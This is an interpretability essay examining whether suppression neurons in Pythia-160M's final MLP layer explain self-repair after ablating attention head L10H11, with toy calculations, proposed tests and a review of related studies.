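The evidence comes from head L10H11 in Pythia-160M. Rushing and Nanda kept the 2% of tokens on which the model compensated most for the loss of this head. For each token, they listed the ten neurons in the last MLP layer that compensated most. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of these tokens. They report the agreement within a prompt only anecdotally, without a figure.

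If each list were a random draw of ten from the layer's 3,072 neurons, every neuron would appear on about 10/3,072, or 0.33%, of the tokens. The most frequent neuron appeared about 49 times as often as that. Chance can't explain the difference, because even with only 1,000 tokens, the top neuron would usually appear on just over 1% of them if the lists were random. But the actual top neuron was missing from at least 84% of the lists, so it can't be a general-purpose eraser for this head.

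The 16% also gives a minimum for the number of neurons involved. There are ten places per token, and no neuron fills more than 0.16 of a place on average, so at least 10/0.16, or 63, different neurons must appear on the lists. Beyond that, the figure leaves a lot open:

- About 63 neurons might each appear on roughly 16% of the tokens, which would look like a stable pool of specialists.
- One neuron might appear on 16% of the tokens and each of the others on about 0.32%, which would look like one recurring neuron among thousands of interchangeable ones.

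The frequencies of all 3,072 neurons would distinguish these cases, but Rushing and Nanda give only the maximum.

The lists also rank neurons by repair, not by erasure, so they may include backup neurons, which promote the correct token more strongly after the ablation. Because the tokens were those with the most repair overall, some of that repair could come from heads in the last layer or from normalisation. On tokens where the last MLP layer did little, the top ten would just be the neurons with the largest of many small changes.

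### How a suppression neuron could repair the loss of a head

The proposal implies a causal chain from the head to the neuron and back to the logit. For a neuron that suppresses years, it would work like this:

1. The head raises the logits of years.
2. The neuron reads the head's output and fires more strongly, because a year is now a plausible next token. This lowers the logits of all years.
3. When the head is missing, a year looks less plausible and the neuron fires less. Years get back some of the logit they lost with the head.

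Let $a$ be the neuron's activation in the normal run, $a'$ its activation after the ablation and $e_t$ its token effect on the correct token $t$. With the normalisation scale fixed, the neuron's share of the repair is

$$(a' - a)\,e_t$$

If the token effect is −0.5 and the activation falls from 1.2 to 0, the repair to the correct token's logit is 0.6. A neuron that suppresses only wrong tokens can't repair the correct token's logit this way, however much its activation changes. This limit could apply to suppression neurons, which Lad and colleagues suggest may lower the probability of invalid tokens.

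The chain could make repair uneven, as in this example. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct token on three prompts. On the first, the correct token is a year, and a year-suppressing neuron subtracts 0.6 from its logit. On the second, it is an opening bracket, and a bracket-suppressing neuron subtracts 0.2. On the third, it is a name, and no neuron suppresses it. Ablating the head silences both neurons, and nothing else in the model responds.

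| Correct token | Head's direct effect | Neuron's direct effect | Change in the logit after ablation | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| An opening bracket | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| A name | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The average self-repair is 0.27, which matches none of the three prompts. A plot of the head's direct effect against the change in the logit would show three different changes in the logit for the same direct effect, so the repair might look noisy. Sorting the prompts by the type of the correct token would remove this noise completely.

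This kind of repair would also be rather limited. Suppose the head raises only the logit of "1970", by 1.0, and the neuron responds by lowering the logit of every year by 0.6. Ablating the head then lowers "1970" by 0.4 and raises "1984" by 0.6, so "1970" still loses the full 1.0 relative to "1984". The model has restored some of the probability of years in general, but none of the difference the head made between years.

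### Different neurons need not mean different amounts

The amount of self-repair can stay the same even when different neurons do the repairing. If a different neuron subtracted 0.3 on each of the three prompts in the example, self-repair would be 0.3 every time.

The reverse is also possible, because a single neuron can repair very different amounts. For example, a year-suppressing neuron might have a constant $b_{\text{in}}$ of −3 and a token effect of −0.5 on each year. The head adds 2 to the neuron's input on every prompt, and other components add an amount that varies between prompts. For simplicity, the activation is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise.

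| Input from other components | Activation in the normal run | Activation without the head | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |

The head sends the neuron the same signal each time, but the repair ranges from 0 to 1.0. Without other evidence for a year, the neuron is inactive with or without the head. With a lot of other evidence, it stays active after the ablation but still responds to the full loss of the head's signal. Many suppression neurons probably have a large negative constant, so such thresholds may be common.

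The 16% result covers only tokens with a lot of repair, so it can't show whether the amount of repair varies with which neurons are involved. Testing this would require comparing these tokens with others on which the head had a similar direct effect but the model repaired little. If they are related, suppression neurons for the correct token should be much less active on the tokens with little repair.

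The amount of compensation can also vary for reasons unrelated to which neurons respond. The normalisation scale may change or, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, the ablation may deliver a different dose. However, they fit their lines to averages over hundreds of statement pairs at each dose, so they haven't shown that the dose predicts compensation on a single prompt either.

### Noise can also change the lists

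Selecting the top ten neurons separately for each token could produce different lists even if the underlying neurons stayed the same. Suppose each neuron's repair is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A neuron then needs a repair of about 2.7 to be among the top ten of 3,072.

There are at least two ways for one unusual neuron to reach this threshold on 16% of the tokens:

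- Its repair also averages zero but varies 2.7 times as widely as that of the other neurons. It may simply have long output weights, and it would probably appear on many lists whichever head one ablated.
- Its repair varies as much as that of the other neurons, but averages 1.7 instead of zero. This neuron helps to repair the head in the same way on every token, and noise keeps it off the list 84% of the time.

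Neither neuron specialises in one form of erasure. This calculation shows that a neuron can be missing from most of the lists without functioning differently on those tokens. It doesn't estimate how much of the 16% is noise, because the actual changes are neither Gaussian nor independent.

The agreement within a prompt also has more than one possible explanation. Nearby positions in a text often have similar candidates for the next token, so the same suppression neurons should be active. But resample ablation, as Rushing and Nanda describe it, takes the replacement outputs for a whole prompt from a single run on another text. If some neurons respond to what the replacement text adds rather than to what the ablation removes, they could also recur within a prompt and change between prompts. Repeating the ablation with several replacement texts for each prompt would separate the two explanations.

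### Are the erasing neurons suppression neurons?

Rushing and Nanda didn't check whether the neurons on their lists pass the skew and kurtosis test, and a negative direct effect on the correct token isn't enough to show that a neuron is a suppression neuron. A neuron with no recognisable pattern in its output weights lowers the logits of about half the vocabulary when active, and a partition neuron can lower those of thousands of unrelated tokens. Either could erase part of a head's output on a particular text without suppressing a coherent group of tokens.

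A suppression neuron can also lower the correct token without erasing the head's output. As in the biography example above, a year-suppressing neuron may respond to evidence for a year from other components, in which case it contributes nothing to self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues studied a neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B that lowers forms of "true" more than other words. They reversed the signal in one or both of the model's two core neurons, which supply much of its answer. Reversing only the one in layer 19 never made the last-layer neuron support the correct answer, however strong the intervention, though many other neurons switched to supporting it. Whether a suppressing neuron compensates can therefore depend on which source of evidence one disturbs, even when both sources carry the same kind of information.

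### Experiments that would test the explanation

The most basic test is to calculate the skew and kurtosis of all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and count how many of the erasing neurons qualify as suppression neurons. The densities that Lad and colleagues report suggest, very roughly, that 4% to 8% of the neurons in a late Pythia layer are suppression neurons, so a random list of ten would contain fewer than one on average. Three or four per list of erasing neurons would be a clear excess.

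But an excess alone wouldn't establish the causal chain. A suppression neuron has an unusually large effect on the tokens in its group, so even a random change in its activation can put it among the top repairers for one of those tokens. The comparison therefore needs the matched control described earlier. If the proposal is right, neurons that suppress years, for example, should also repair mainly where the correct token is a year.

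The claim about amounts needs a different test, which is to predict the repair from the group to which the correct token belongs. Let $R$ be the last MLP layer's repair on a token and $g$ the token's group. The share of the variation that the groups explain is

$$\frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid g]\big)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the group averages. Suppose years, brackets and names are equally common and have average repairs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, as in the three-prompt example. The variance of these averages is 0.062. The groups explain 86% of the variation if repair within each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 20% if the standard deviation is 0.5. In the second case, most of the unevenness must have another cause.

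For a fair test, the groups have to come from the neurons' output weights before anyone looks at the repair, because with enough groups one could always find some that fit. The ablation should also change the head's output by a similar amount in every group. Otherwise, a difference between years and brackets might arise only because the head contributes more on years. Measuring the MLP layer's repair instead of the total excludes the effect of the normalisation scale.

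A related test measures the repair in the difference between the logits of two tokens from the same group, such as "1970" and "1984". If the repair comes from neurons that suppress all years about equally, it should largely disappear from this difference. Any repair that remains must come from something that distinguishes between years, such as a backup head that also promotes "1970".

One can also freeze the suppression neurons by holding their activations at their normal values while ablating the head. In the three-prompt example, freezing the year-suppressing neuron would make the logit fall by 1.0 instead of 0.4. Freezing neurons in the last MLP layer adds little to what their direct effects already show, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after them. With the normalisation scale fixed, the lost repair is the sum of the frozen neurons' shares. The experiment is more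 informative for neurons in earlier layers, whose changes can affect later components. Choosing the neurons by their weights is also important, because freezing the neurons that repaired most is bound to reduce the repair.

To support the explanation, freezing would have to make the repair more even and not just smaller. If $R_N$ is the repair that the chosen neurons supply and $R$ is now the total repair, their share of the unevenness is

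$$\frac{\text{Cov}(R_N, R)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

In the three-prompt example, the neurons' share of the unevenness is 1, since they supply all the repair. Suppose instead that neurons restored 0.3 on each of the three prompts, and normalisation restored 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The neurons would then account for half of the average repair but none of the unevenness.

### What later papers have tested

A limited search for papers published since 2024 found none that report these experiments on ordinary text. A few papers report parts of them on narrower tasks, mostly with attention heads instead of neurons.

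Ahmad and colleagues come closest to matching the two sets, because they chose components by their output weights before testing any responses. One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowers "false" and its variants the most, while the tokens it raises most are unrelated fragments. This pattern is expected of a suppression neuron, although the researchers didn't calculate the neuron's skew or kurtosis.

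In the normal run, this neuron reduced the correct answer's lead by about 2.9 logits on both true and false statements. The measure compares the neuron's activation on a statement with its activation on the matching statement of the opposite kind, so the reduction means that the neuron lowers "false" more when the statement is false. This fits the finding that suppression neurons fire when their group is likely. When the researchers gave the two core neurons their activations from the opposite statement, the reduction shrank to about 0.5 logits.

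This is good evidence that a neuron can suppress a group of tokens because of an earlier signal, and stop when the signal changes. But the signal here comes from two neurons, not an attention head. And since the answer to every prompt is "true" or "false", the experiment can't show whether a different set of neurons would take over for years or brackets.

Gupta and colleagues ran the freezing experiment on attention heads. They chose the backup heads on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 2,000 new ones. Pythia-410M normally makes up for all 0.80 logits of direct effect that the ablation removes. With the backup heads and two copy suppression heads frozen, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by 0.73 logits. These heads therefore account for nearly all the repair in that model.

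Freezing doesn't always give such a clear result. In Pythia-2.8B, an ablation that removed 0.89 logits lowered the lead by 1.77, about twice as much, once both sets of heads were frozen. Gupta and colleagues note that the increase includes the effects on later components, so it doesn't measure the heads' share of the repair alone. The same problem would arise with suppression neurons in any layer before the last.

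They also tested what the copy suppression heads and backup heads respond to. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, rather than ablating the retrieval heads completely. The copy suppression heads still raised their contribution to the correct name, so they respond directly to the retrieval heads. The backup heads barely changed, which suggests that their response to a full ablation depends on other components in between. The same intervention on a suppression neuron would show whether it responds directly to the head's output or to evidence for a year from elsewhere.

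Comparing model sizes suggests a simple way to predict the amount of repair. A component that only stops suppressing a token can't restore more than it was removing. The copy suppression heads reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, but by only 0.2 in Pythia-12B. When an ablation removed 0.5 logits, reduced suppression made up for about 73% of the loss in the smaller model and just over 10% in the larger one. One could similarly add up how much the suppression neurons lower the correct token's logit in the normal run, and check whether tokens with more suppression show more repair.

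However, these are averages for whole models, from prompts that always ask for a name. They support the general idea that the amount of suppression limits the amount of repair, but they don't explain why repair differs between two tokens in the same model.

Gong and colleagues add some evidence that the compensating components can be predicted. In 11 of 12 test cases, which covered four kinds of mechanism, the heads whose importance grew most after an ablation tended to supply more repair. However, this method favours backups over components that erase.

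Patrawala and colleagues' result on opposition between adjacent layers is less relevant here than it looks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens with the most opposition included "202" and "201", which begin many recent years, and several kinds of brackets. Years and brackets are also the groups of tokens suppressed in two of the clearest examples of suppression neurons. But Patrawala and colleagues counted the opposition at the position where the model reads the token, whereas a late suppression neuron acts on the prediction of the next token. The opposition is also absent from GPT-2, the model in which Gurnee and colleagues found those two neurons.
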